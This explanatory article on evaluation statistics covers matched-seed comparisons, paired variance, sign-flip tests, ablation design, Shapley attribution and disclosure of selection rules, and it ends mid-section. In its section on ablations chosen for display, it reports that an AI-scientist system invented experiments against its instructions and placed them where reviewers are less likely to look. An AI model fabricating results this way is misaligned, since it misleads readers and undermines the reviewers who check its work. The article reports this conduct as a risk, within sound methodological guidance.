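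Reading the paper is a poor way to detect such selection. The researchers gave another language model 200 projects, half of which involved after-the-fact selection. It classified 53.5% correctly from the paper alone, barely better than guessing, and 70.0% when it also had the logs and code. With the logs and code, it still missed a third of the projects with selection and wrongly flagged 27% of those without. These experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones may be better at both finding and hiding such selection.

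## How matched-seed comparisons work

The corrections described so far deal with scores that someone has already selected. Researchers who are still planning a comparison can prevent selection among runs by deciding in advance which runs to make and then reporting all of them. If they also use matched seeds, which means running every method on the same list of seeds and comparing the scores seed by seed, some of the random variation may cancel out. The procedure has five steps:

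1. Tune each method and fix its configuration.
2. Write down a list of seeds, leaving out any used in tuning.
3. Run every method once on every seed in the list.
4. For each seed, subtract the old method's score from the new method's.
5. Report every difference, their mean, and a confidence interval for the mean.

Here is an invented comparison with five seeds:

| Seed | Old method | New method | Difference |
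|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2 | 72.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 70.9 | 71.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 68.3 | 69.3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 70.6 | 71.2 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 70.0 | 71.0 | 1.0 |

Seed 3 gave both methods their lowest score. Comparing the new method's run on seed 3 with the old method's run on seed 2 would make the new method look 1.6 points worse, although it scored higher on every seed.

### Why subtracting reduces noise

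On a given seed, let a be the distance of the new method's score from its long-run average, and b the same distance for the old method. The noise in the difference is a − b, and its average square is

average of a² + average of b² − 2 × average of ab.

The average of a² is the new method's variance, s₁², and the average of b² is the old method's, s₀². The average of ab is the covariance, which equals ρ × s₁ × s₀, where ρ is the correlation between the two methods' scores on the same seed. Averaging over n seeds divides the variance by n, so the mean difference has variance

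(s₁² + s₀² − 2ρ × s₁ × s₀) / n.

If each method runs on its own seeds, a and b are unrelated and the term with ρ disappears. A positive correlation makes the variance smaller, and a negative one makes it larger.

Simulation researchers have used this technique since the 1950s under the name "common random numbers". *FlowCred* (2026) derives the same formula for a video generator and uses it to compare prompts by their rewards with the same seed.

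Suppose there are n = 5 seeds and both standard deviations are 1 point. The standard error of the mean difference is √(2/5) = 0.63 points with independent seeds. With matched seeds and a correlation of ρ = 0.8, it is √(0.4/5) = 0.28 points. When the two standard deviations are equal, matching has the same effect on the variance as multiplying the number of seeds by 1/(1 − ρ), which is five here. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, calls this the effective sample size.

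An appendix by Bouthillier and colleagues overstates the gain from pairing. It gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as the sum of the two methods' standard deviations, which would be 2 points here. It should add the variances and take the square root, which gives √2, or about 1.41 points.

### What pairing costs

The scores in the table have standard deviations of about 1 and a correlation of about 0.8. To get a 95% interval, researchers multiply the standard error by a factor from the t distribution, which accounts for estimating the noise from only a few runs. Five differences leave four degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information about the noise), which gives a factor of 2.78. The interval is therefore 1.0 ± 0.79, or about 0.2 to 1.8.

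Two independent groups of five runs have eight degrees of freedom, so the t multiplier for a 95% interval is only 2.31. But the standard error is larger than in the paired analysis, and the interval is 1.0 ± 1.46, or about −0.5 to 2.5. This interval includes zero, while the paired interval does not.

If the correlation were zero, pairing would make the interval wider. The standard error would be 0.63 either way, but the half-width would be 1.76 with pairing and 1.46 without. The correlation has to be high enough to make up for the lost degrees of freedom:

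| Seeds per method | Factor, paired | Factor, independent | Correlation above which pairing narrows the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.78 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 2.31 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.10 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 2.02 | 0.06 |

When the correlation is zero, pairing loses almost no efficiency with 20 seeds, but it loses a noticeable amount with the three or five that many papers use. Sharma writes that pairing loses nothing in this case, and Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing whenever there is doubt because, they say, it can't hurt.

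Researchers can't estimate the correlation precisely enough from a few seeds to choose between a paired and an unpaired analysis. If five seeds show a correlation of 0.8, a standard 95% interval for the true value runs from about −0.3 to 0.99. Running both analyses and publishing the narrower interval would be another form of selective reporting, so researchers should specify the analysis in the plan, along with the list of seeds.

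### The sign-flip test

The t interval assumes that the differences are roughly normal, and five differences are too few to check this. The sign-flip test doesn't need that assumption. If the two methods were interchangeable, swapping their labels on any seed would reverse the sign of that seed's difference and give an equally likely result. The five differences would then have 2⁵ = 32 equally likely sign patterns. The p-value is the share of these patterns whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean.

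All five differences in the table are positive. Of the 32 possible sign patterns, only this one and its reverse, with all five negative, give a mean of at least 1.0 in absolute value, so p = 2/32 = 0.0625. Five seeds cannot give a smaller two-sided p-value with this test, even if the new method leads by 50 points on each. Six seeds can reach 2/64, or 0.031. A one-sided test on five seeds can also reach 0.031, but it is valid only if the researchers chose the direction beforehand.

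The paired t-test gives p = 0.024 for the same data. The two p-values differ because the t-test assumes that the paired differences are normally distributed. When Akhtar's team compared AdamW and Muon on five shared seeds, a sign-flip test could not have reached p = 0.05 on any single task, even though Muon won every pair.

This test needs at least six seeds, and often more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a point when s = 1, researchers need about 64 runs per method with independent seeds, or about 15 with matched seeds and a correlation of 0.8. Bouthillier and colleagues instead measure how often one method beats the other. They calculate that reliably detecting a 75% win rate takes 29 runs of each method, and a 55% win rate takes more than 700.

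If an interval for the difference between two methods includes zero, that doesn't show the methods are equally good. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) propose setting a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and declaring the methods equivalent only if a 90% interval lies within it. In an earlier comparison of two training methods, Knopov had run each twice and found average AUCs within 0.006 of each other. With a margin of 0.01 and the noise in that comparison, a test using two runs per method would find equivalence only about 3% of the time, even if the methods were identical. An 80% chance would require twelve runs per method.

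### What each part of the design prevents

Sharing seeds between methods reduces noise but doesn't correct selection bias, which the rest of the design guards against. Running both methods the same number of times gives neither more chances of a lucky score. Fixing the list of seeds in advance keeps researchers from picking seeds by their results, and reporting every run keeps them from dropping bad ones.

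Choosing seeds after seeing the results brings the bias back, even if both methods use the same seeds. Suppose two equally good methods run on 20 shared seeds, with s = 1 and ρ = 0.8, and a paper reports only the five seeds most favourable to the new method. The new method will lead by 0.77 points on average. In 99% of cases, all five published differences will favour it, and the table will look like a proper matched-seed comparison. Without the correlation, the false lead would average 1.72 points, so matching reduces this bias along with the noise but doesn't remove it.

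*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends reporting an interval for the difference between two algorithms instead of a separate interval for each. It also warns that "the seed is NOT a tuneable hyperparameter", and that researchers should not discard a failed run or replace it with a run from another seed. DQN, a widely used algorithm, fails badly in about 5% of runs on one simple navigation task. At that rate, ten runs have about a 60% chance of including no failures, in which case the measured average is too high and the measured spread too small.

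They also tested how reliable tuning scores are. If researchers tune DQN on another simple task and report the winning configuration's score from the search, they overstate the best configuration's average performance about 96% of the time. Running the chosen configuration again on new seeds removes this bias, so the seed list should exclude seeds used in tuning.

Matched seeds do not correct for unequal tuning either, and a case study by Patterson and colleagues shows how much that can matter. They tried to reproduce a 2018 comparison in which the algorithm SAC beat the older DDPG at controlling a simulated running robot. The original used five runs per algorithm. When they ran each algorithm 30 times, SAC's average was lower than published. Adding a random exploration phase that was in the code but not in the paper raised the average to about the published level, but the runs still varied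 more than the published ones. Keeping only the best five of the 30 runs for each algorithm gave the closest match. This does not prove that the original team chose its seeds, since five runs can agree closely by luck.

They then ran DDPG with settings tuned for this task. Without the exploration phase, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. Running the original comparison on shared seeds would only have given a more precise estimate of the advantage over a poorly tuned baseline.

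### Twenty-two seeds in a simulated economy

Sharma measured the benefit of pairing seeds in a simulation where 100 households and a government all learn through reinforcement learning. The government sets taxes, and in one version it can also pay every household a basic income. Sharma trained and evaluated both versions on the same 22 seeds, under three goals for the government.

Across the seeds, the two versions' results correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 for output per person and 0.68 to 0.96 for wealth inequality. The table shows the estimated effect of basic income when the government's goal combined high output with low inequality. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all households have the same amount to 1 when one household has everything.

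| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth inequality | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Income inequality | −0.022 | −0.044 to −0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| Taxes as a share of output | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |
| Output per person (hundred thousands) | −0.9 | −3.1 to 1.3 | −23.1 to 21.2 |

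The paired and unpaired intervals come from the same 44 runs, so the estimates are identical and only the matching by seed differs. The reduction in wealth inequality is clear with pairing, but without pairing it can't be distinguished from noise. Pairing also makes the interval for output per person a tenth as wide.

Across the three goals, Sharma reports 12 such comparisons. Four of the paired intervals exclude zero, but none of the independent ones do. Judging by their widths, only the two strongest results, both on wealth inequality, would remain significant after Holm's correction for 12 tests.

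The correlations are high, probably because each seed leads the simulated government towards one of a few broad tax regimes, and adding a basic income only adjusts that regime. For a given seed, the two versions' output typically differed by 6% to 15% of the variation between seeds. For wealth inequality the figure was 53% to 67%, which fits its lower correlations. The conditions also favoured pairing, since the two versions used the same learning algorithm and differed in a single policy instrument. Sharma presents the study as a demonstration on one simulator and leaves open how far it applies elsewhere.

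### When a shared seed has little effect in common

A seed fixes the sequence of numbers that a random number generator produces, and a program takes those numbers in order. Two programs with the same seed stay aligned only while they draw the same quantity of numbers. Patterson and colleagues describe two agents with the same seed, one of which has an extra output layer. Setting that layer's initial weights uses additional numbers, so the simulated world, which draws from the same sequence afterwards, starts that agent in a different place. The two agents then learn from quite different experience.

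The remedy is to give the agent and its environment separate random number generators. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) extended this approach in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, which deals with disease modelling. In most such models, one extra draw, for instance because a vaccinated person avoids an infection, shifts the random numbers used for every later event in the population. Their software uses a separate stream of random numbers for each kind of decision and resets the streams to a known state at every time step. In some applications, this cut the number of simulations needed for a given precision more than tenfold.

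Separate random streams can't align the initial weights of two neural networks with different architectures, because those weights don't correspond. Bouthillier and colleagues expect little benefit from pairing initial weights in that case, though the methods can still share data splits and data order.

*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably send otherwise identical networks towards different solutions. Jordan multiplied a single weight of an image classifier by 1.001 before a long training run. The resulting network disagreed with the undisturbed one on 5.14% of its predictions, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with different seeds. A new learning rate or an added component disturbs training far more, so by the end of training, using the same seed for both methods may have almost no effect common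 to both.

A seed may also have little overall effect on performance for two methods to share. Jordan found that a fully trained network's errors on different test images are nearly independent from one run to the next. Of 60,000 networks, 36.2% classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were unrelated, 22.0% of the networks would get both right, and 21.8% did. A seed that is lucky for one method then has no general advantage that could help another. In shorter training runs, a small disturbance caused less divergence and there were real differences in quality between runs, so pairing is more likely to work there.

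Hardware differences can also break the match between runs. Bouthillier and colleagues ran each of five seeds five times to check that their programs were repeatable, and found many bugs. Different models of graphics processor still gave different results, and one image-analysis program never became fully repeatable. Researchers can use the same check before relying on pairing. If two runs of the same method on the same seed differ as much as runs on different seeds, sharing that seed with another method can't help.

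Direct measurements of ρ across training seeds in ordinary supervised learning are hard to find, so the nearest figures come from other kinds of pairing. *OSCC* (2026), a study of games with hidden information, reports that pairing reduced the variance of differences to about 44% of its value without pairing in each of five training seeds. That implies a correlation of about 0.56 if both sides were equally noisy, but the study appears to have paired simulated games, not training runs. In *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026), the scores of two training procedures had a correlation of 0.95 across ten data splits, which fell to 0.68 after the models were quantized to 8-bit integers. These two correlations come from shared data, with three seeds averaged in each split, so they don't show how much correlation a shared seed would produce.

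Researchers can add to this evidence without running new experiments by publishing the score of every run. Readers can then calculate the correlation between the two columns.

### Branching from the same trained model

Kwok and colleagues found that sensitivity to small disturbances fades quickly as training goes on, so pairing is more promising when both methods share the early part of training and differ only later. Sellam and colleagues used such a design in 2021 with their 25 retrained copies of BERT. They continued training each copy on sentences with swapped gender pronouns, to weaken the model's association of occupations with men or women, and compared each altered copy with its own original.

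The association is the correlation between the model's choices and real employment statistics. It ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 among the originals and from 0.0 to 0.4 among the altered copies. Because the ranges overlap, comparing one original with an unrelated altered copy could have shown either a higher or a lower association in the copy. Within pairs, the association fell for most seeds, by 0.162 on average (p = 0.001).

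The p-value comes from a procedure called the Multi-Bootstrap, which accounts for luck in both the seeds and the test examples. Each of its 1,000 repetitions resamples the 25 seeds and the test examples (here grouped into 60 occupations) with replacement, then recalculates the average difference. In a paired comparison, both methods get the same resampled seeds and examples in every repetition, so whatever the methods have in common still cancels. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the effect has the wrong sign.

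Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 new models from scratch on the altered sentences. These models had no matching originals, so they resampled the seeds for each group separately. The association was 0.064 weaker in the new models than in the altered copies, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.132). Resampling only the occupations would have given p = 0.053. Resampling only the seeds would have given p = 0.005, so a researcher who ignored the limited number of occupations could have reported a clear effect.

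The Multi-Bootstrap needs a reasonable number of seeds. Knopov and Shvai tested a similar two-level procedure in simulations where most of the noise came from training. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference 84% of the time with two runs per method, and 94% to 95% of the time with five to eight.

### Pairing on test items

Most benchmark comparisons are already paired in another way, because both models answer the same questions. Some questions are hard for every model, and taking the difference question by question removes that shared difficulty. The variance formula is the same, with questions in place of seeds. The correlation between paired scores is often high. In Knopov and Shvai's data, the scores that two runs gave to the same images correlated at 0.79 to 0.92.

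Pairing two models' scores by question compares only those models, not the methods used to train them. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations, when scores varied a lot between training runs, 95% intervals based only on resampling test items contained the true difference between the methods about 53% of the time. Adding runs did not help, because the calculation still left out the variation between them.

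Pairing on seeds has the opposite limitation, since extra seeds do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

A shared seed can control training or the test tasks, so readers need to check which one a paper means. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) reports results on 24 shared seeds, which generated the sequences of test tasks, and its main comparisons involved no retraining. Each sequence has 60 tasks of eight recurring types, and a model may build reusable tools for only three of the types, so it should wait to see which types recur. On the same 24 sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 committed to a type at first sight 4% of the time when the task was an abstract game with coloured balls, and 99% of the time when it had to write working scripts. Because both versions used the same sequences, differences between sequences did not cause this gap.

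Comparisons across seeds are harder to interpret when the test questions change too. Xu and colleagues found that the ranking of STaR and majority voting reversed between seeds, but they had tested the first seed's models on the full set of problems and the other two seeds' models on a sample of only 175. They rescored the first seed on the same 175 problems, and the reversal remained.

Subtracting within each seed also shows that three seeds can establish little. STaR raised accuracy by 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points, while majority voting changed it by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0. STaR therefore led by 1.6, 8.4 and 7.9 points. The average lead was 6.0 points, but its 95% t interval runs from −3.4 to 15.4, which includes zero.

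In many studies with small datasets, the seed determines how the data are split into training and test sets. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), for example, compares algorithms with a paired t-test over 50 seeds, giving both algorithms the same training and test sets for each seed. But when all the splits come from one dataset, they share examples, so the differences measured with different seeds are not independent and an ordinary t-test underestimates the uncertainty.

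*Beyond Differences* (2026) uses a standard correction for this. If J seeds give differences with variance s², and differences from any two seeds have a correlation of r, the variance of their mean is

s² × (1/J + r/(1 − r)).

With r = 0.2, the standard error is 1.5 times what the ordinary formula gives for five seeds and 2.9 times for 30 seeds. Adding seeds can't bring the variance below a quarter of s². In that study, which compared models that predict how people respond to a treatment, the choice of test examples accounted for a median of 88% of the variance in paired differences on one measure and 70% on another. Those comparisons would have become more precise with more test data, but only slightly more precise with more seeds.

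## What a matched-seed ablation can show

A matched-seed comparison measures the difference in performance between two systems. Systems in a benchmark table usually differ in several ways, so even a precise measurement can't show which change produced the difference. An ablation removes or replaces one component and keeps the rest fixed, to measure what that component contributes.

To measure how much a component adds, rather than just show that their selected system beats another, researchers compare versions of the system, called arms, that differ only in that component and share their data, training length, tuning budget, selection rule and seeds. *More* (2026), which presents a training method for language models that reason, lists what its ablations hold equal, including the evaluation schedule and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. The checkpoint rule is easy to overlook. If researchers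 report the best checkpoint for the full system but the last one for the ablated arms, they credit the component with gains that came from checkpoint selection.

Equal training length also means comparing finished runs. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training, so the optimizer with the lower loss at an intermediate checkpoint may finish with the higher one.

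### Dividing a gain of 2.0 points

Suppose a paper reports 72.0 for its new system and 70.0 for the baseline. The authors tried 100 configurations of their system and five of the baseline, and their model is also larger. To find out what the new component contributes, they tune and train two systems in between, then run all four on the same ten fresh seeds:

| System | Configurations tried | Model | New component | Mean score | Gain over the row above |
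|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published baseline | 5 | Original size | No | 70.0 | |
| Baseline with equal search | 100 | Original size | No | 70.5 | 0.5 |
| Larger baseline | 100 | Larger | No | 71.4 | 0.9 |
| Full system | 100 | Larger | Yes | 72.0 | 0.6 |

The component accounts for 0.6 of the 2.0 points. Extra search accounts for 0.5 points, about the same as the gain from running 100 trials instead of five in the earlier example of unequal tuning.

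The smaller gain is also harder to establish. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.63 points, as in the previous section's example, ten seeds give a 95% interval of 0.6 ± 0.45. With five seeds, the margin would be 0.79 and the interval would include zero, though five would have been more than enough to establish the headline gain. These intervals don't account for luck in the search, because each arm was tuned only once.

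### What each design can support

Researchers can design an ablation in several ways, and the results support different claims:

| Choice | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Remove the component | The system scores this much lower without the component and whatever came with it, such as extra parameters |
| Replace it with an inert part of equal size | The component contributes more than its size or computation would |
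| Keep the full system's settings in every arm | The component helps at those settings |
| Retune every arm with the same budget | The component helps people who tune whichever version they use |
| Take one part out of the full system | The part adds this much when the others are present |
| Add one part to the baseline | The part adds this much on its own |
| Train every combination | Both of the last two claims, and how the parts affect one another |

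Researchers often modify a component instead of removing it. In *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) collected 230 ablations from 83 papers and found that 59% modified a component and 41% removed one.

Replacing a component with an inert version, instead of just removing it, can change the conclusion of an ablation. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested a program that warns an AI agent when a tool's output breaks an expected rule. Adding the warnings raised the number of completed tasks from 12 to 16 out of 57 with one model and from 14 to 17 with another. In a placebo arm, the agent got the identical warning slightly later, attached to an output that broke no rule, and completed 17 and 15 tasks. The well-timed warnings beat the placebo by only 0.88 percentage points on average, with an interval from −4.4 to 6.1. In a plain removal ablation, the gain would have seemed to come from detecting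 errors, but badly timed warnings produced nearly the same gain. However, 57 tasks are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the timing.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with automatic graders, describes a larger case from reinforcement learning for mathematics. Correct rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 29.1 points and random rewards raised it by 21.4, so most of the gain did not depend on the rewards being right. Other model families improved little or got worse with random rewards, and researchers still disagree about why Qwen improved. One possibility is that it had already seen the test problems, since given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Another is that the training algorithm amplifies habits the model already had, in which case the random rewards were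 not inert.

Scrambling a component's content is a different test from removing it. In *Beyond Correctness*, Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied models that use background knowledge about a table, such as the meaning of its column names. Researchers often measure the value of correct names by the drop in accuracy when the names are shuffled, but wrong names can do harm that missing names would not. On a credit dataset, the correct names gave an AUC 0.066 higher than shuffled names, yet 0.003 lower than neutral labels. On a bank dataset, shuffling understated their value, as the correct names gave an AUC 0.032 lower than shuffled names but 0.089 higher than neutral labels.

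The comparison with shuffled names shows that the model uses the names, but only the comparison with neutral labels shows that they improve its predictions. Sheem and colleagues checked 18 published claims that such knowledge improves prediction. One had a control that clearly isolated the benefit, 11 did not, and the descriptions of the other six were too vague to tell. The claims come from nine studies in one small field, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

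An ablation's result also depends on whether researchers retrain the model without the part or switch the part off in a finished model. The rest of a finished model has learned to work with the part, so switching it off can cause damage that retraining would have avoided. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) adds that accuracy cannot fall below a floor. If removing either of two parts reduces a model to guessing, the two will look equally important even if one matters far more.

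### Contributions that do not add up

The table that divided the 2.0 points added the larger model first and the component second. Suppose the authors also train the missing combination, the component on the original model:

| | Without the component | With the component |
|---|---|---|
| Original size | 70.5 | 71.3 |
| Larger model | 71.4 | 72.0 |

The component now adds 0.8 points to the original model but only 0.6 to the larger one. Adding both parts to the baseline raises the score by 1.5 points. Adding each part alone raises it by 0.8 and 0.9, which sum to 1.7, while removing each part alone from the full system lowers it by 0.6 and 0.7, which sum to 1.3.

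*CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a study of recommender systems, measures this mismatch with the usual interaction formula, which takes the score with both parts, subtracts the score with each part alone, and adds the score with neither. The result is 72.0 − 71.3 − 71.4 + 70.5 = −0.2. An interaction combines four noisy scores, so its standard error is √2 times that of a difference between two scores. With the noise assumed above, researchers would need about 160 seeds per arm for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.2 points.

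A negative interaction often means that the parts can substitute for each other. *ModelLens* (2026), which predicts which model will suit a task, found one between a model's name and its written description. Each helped considerably alone but less when the other was present, so removing one at a time understated their contributions.

Separate ablations can also overstate the combined gain when components depend on each other. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reverted four components of a modern Transformer, the standard design for language models, to early versions. They measured how much less computation the modern version needed to reach the same loss. Multiplying the gains from separate ablations predicted a factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was 1.33 using curves fitted across model sizes, or 2.7 using individual training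 runs. They suggest an analogy with cars, in which a Model T engine might work worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates the progress in each.

Authors who want contributions that add up to the total gain can average each part's contribution over every order of adding the parts. This average is the Shapley value, and in the example it gives 0.7 points to the component and 0.8 to the larger model. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses it for economic forecasts, where each order of changing the inputs gives an exact breakdown, but the breakdowns differ. The average is a fair way to divide credit, but adding the component doesn't raise either model's score by 0.7 points. Someone deciding whether to add the component to the larger model needs its gain on that model, which is 0.6 points.

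Training every combination of k parts takes 2^k arms, before counting seeds. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used eight of the 16 possible combinations of four parts, chosen so that interactions between two parts do not distort the estimate for any single part. With only eight combinations, however, some of those interactions cannot be told apart.

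### An advantage of memory that was mostly a clock

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) shows how a well-measured difference can be given the wrong explanation. It compares two agents in a small simulated grid, where each must pick up a red ball and ignore a green key. The agent sees only the squares in front of it and has 32 steps, and the reward for success shrinks with each step. One agent used an LSTM, a network that carries information from step to step, and the other used an MLP, a simple network without memory.

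Each agent trained on the same 30 seeds. The LSTM succeeded in 84.0% of test episodes and the MLP in 58.9%, a gap of 25.1 points with a 95% interval from 20.8 to 29.5. The LSTM was ahead on 29 seeds and tied on the other.

To find out how many seeds such a comparison needs, Reveron-Fonseca replayed every trained agent three more times on every map and split the variation into four parts: differences between seeds, differences between maps, maps that suited particular seeds, and luck in a single episode. For a fixed set of test maps, the differences between maps cancel, and the gap measured on one seed has variance

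V = σ²(seed) + σ²(seed × map) / M + σ²(episode) / (M × R),

with M maps and R evaluations per map. Detecting a true gap of δ with 80% probability takes about 7.85 × V / δ² seeds.

| Measure | Seeds for a 20-point gap | Seeds for a 10-point gap | Seeds for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate after training | 3 | 11 | 43 |
| Yes/no verdict that the agent learned the task | 24 | 93 | 369 |

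The verdict was "yes" if the agent reached about 75% success at two successive checks during training. Luck in the episodes made up 76% of the verdict's variance, and replaying the saved agents changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. Three evaluations per check would halve the number of seeds needed for the verdict. For the success rate, they would reduce the number only from 43 to 36, because most of the variation in success rate came from real differences between trained agents.

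Sharing the seeds seems to have reduced the noise very little. The success rates had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points across seeds, so the gap between them would have a standard deviation of about 12 points if the seeds were independent. The width of the published interval implies about the same value. The two networks have different designs, so sharing a seed probably did little to correlate their results, and the precision came from running 30 seeds.

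The results from those seeds established that the gap was real, but not that memory caused it. In every pair, the LSTM was also 3.9 times as large as the MLP and could count steps, which the MLP could not. More seeds would only have given a more precise estimate of the combined effect of these differences.

Reveron-Fonseca therefore trained further agents on new seeds and scored them on 64 sealed maps that no run had used:

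| Agent | Parameters | Memory | Told the time step | Success on sealed maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 11,367 | Yes | No | 95.0% |
| Wide MLP with clock | 11,399 | No | Yes | 91.7% |
| LSTM erased at every step | 11,367 | No | No | 67.0% |
| MLP with last four views and clock | 11,381 | Four steps | Yes | 74.2% |
| Small MLP | 2,919 | No | No | 61.9% |
| Wide MLP without clock (exploratory) | 11,401 | No | No | 65.1% |
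| Erased LSTM with clock (exploratory) | 11,495 | No | Yes | 91.5% |
| Small MLP with clock (exploratory) | 2,951 | No | Yes | 90.7% |

A plan written before these runs began fixed the main comparisons and required a lead of at least 15 points. The LSTM beat the equally large MLP with a clock by only 3.3 points (0.9 to 6.0), which fell short of that requirement. It beat the erased LSTM by 28.0 points, which met it. But giving the erased LSTM the time step restored 24 points, so the LSTM mostly used its memory to keep track of time. Without that check, the 28.0-point lead would have looked like proof that remembering the surroundings matters.

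Reveron-Fonseca fixed the analysis before opening the sealed maps, and recorded a digital fingerprint of the analysis. The plan was not publicly registered. A third planned comparison was never run, but it still counted in Holm's correction. The three exploratory agents were added later. The wide MLP without a clock was added after an interim look at 46 runs, and the other two after the main result, when other agents' scores on the sealed maps were already known.

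On the ten seeds that all agents share, the study attributes 9% of the 34-point difference between the small MLP and the LSTM to width, 78% to the clock and 13% to whatever else the LSTM does. This division relies on an exploratory agent and on adding width before the clock. Adding the clock first would give about 84% to the clock and 3% to width. The clock accounts for most of the difference in either order, and the effects are too large for the late addition of these agents to explain them.

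The remaining 3.3 points are less certain. The study tuned the wide MLP over three learning rates but kept the LSTM at its original rate, so a tuned LSTM might lead by more. The study also covers only one task, with tiny networks. A clock may not help on a task where the reward does not depend on time.

### Settings that suit the full system

Authors usually tune the full system and then remove parts without retuning, so part of the ablated arms' drop in performance may come from poor tuning.

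Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this problem by comparing training datasets in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* They trained a 125-million-parameter language model on two versions of a text collection, one with duplicates removed more strictly. The original version was better at one learning rate, but the stricter version was better at a slightly higher rate. The results were averages over three seeds, so more seeds would not have revealed the problem.

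The remedy is to retune every arm with the same budget. Gundlach and colleagues tried three learning rates for each ablation and extended the range when the best was not their default. If that takes too much compute, Wang and colleagues suggest comparing datasets at a very low learning rate. Across 23 ways of preparing training data, the ranking from small models trained this way correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from tuned billion-parameter models. They tested this only for choices of data, so it may not work for other components.

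An ablation with frozen settings is still informative because its bias favors the full system. Apart from noise, retuning can only improve the ablated arm. If removing a part doesn't reduce performance even at settings chosen for the full system, the part is probably unnecessary.

### Ablations chosen for display

Authors also decide which ablations to run and which to report, so an ablation table can be as selective as the main one. A component that proved useless may not appear in it.

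AI-written papers can also report extra experiments that were never run. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) found that its system did this even though its instructions forbade it. The invented experiments often appeared in the ablation or analysis sections, where reviewers are less likely to notice them than in the main results.

Peer review provides a partial check. Abramovich and Chechik found that almost half of the 2023–2025 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had at least one review that mentioned ablations. In a sample of 50 papers where reviewers had asked for a specific missing ablation, authors added it in 41 cases, so useful experiments were often feasible but unreported. AI tools are not yet a dependable substitute for such reviewers, since the best system in the study found only about 45% of the ablations it should have proposed.

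Authors can further limit selective reporting by fixing the list of ablations in advance and publishing every result. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) ran seven sets of ablations on 256 shared seeds and stored all 77 of its chosen comparisons, including those with zero or negative differences. The paper states that this plan was written after the first results were seen. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends giving ablations the same seeds and confidence intervals as the main result, with a correction for the number of components tested. Following this advice would require more seeds in many papers, because a component's contribution is usually smaller than the headline gain.

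### From small models to large ones

Most researchers only have the compute to run ablations on small models, where a component's contribution may differ from its contribution at full scale. In the optimizer study by Wen and colleagues, gains shrank as models grew. Muon was the best optimizer for small amounts of data relative to model size, but Kron and Soap overtook it when there was eight times as much.

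Small experiments can also understate a gain. When Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The savings from the four newer Transformer components barely grew as the target got harder.

Repeating an ablation at several sizes can show whether the gain grows or shrinks with model size, but it gives only a rough estimate of the gain far beyond the largest model tested. The largest Transformers in that study had 29 million parameters. Its extrapolation to 2023 computing budgets gave a 3,360-fold total efficiency gain over LSTMs, but changing one fitted difference in slope by 25% moved that figure as low as 485 or as high as 35,860.

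Changing the dataset can alter a result as much as changing the scale. In *RelateAnything*, Neau (2026) studied models that describe how objects in an image relate to each other, and measured improvements both on data like the training data and on other datasets. The gains were about five times as large on data like the training data, and a change chosen because it helped there could make the model worse on the other datasets.

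## Disclosing and auditing a selection rule

Readers can apply the corrections described in earlier sections only if authors explain how they chose the numbers in a table. A useful explanation covers these facts:

| What to disclose | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| How many runs, configurations and checkpoints were in the pool | Estimate how far chance alone would lift the best score |
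| What varied within the pool | Separate luck with seeds from real differences between settings |
| Which score, on which data, decided the choice | Recognise hindsight selection |
| Whether one choice served the whole row | Tell whether the row describes a single system |
| Which runs failed or were discarded, and why | Judge whether the reported mean is complete |
| The same facts for every baseline | Check that both sides had equal chances |

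Authors usually know these facts already. *Show Your Work* stresses that its recommendations concern reporting and require no further experiments. It cites a 2018 extension of BERT as a good example. The researchers said their scores came from the best of 20 or 100 random initialisations, and they published the distribution of validation results, so readers could see how many attempts such a score takes.

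### A model caption and table

Two sentences are enough for most tables:

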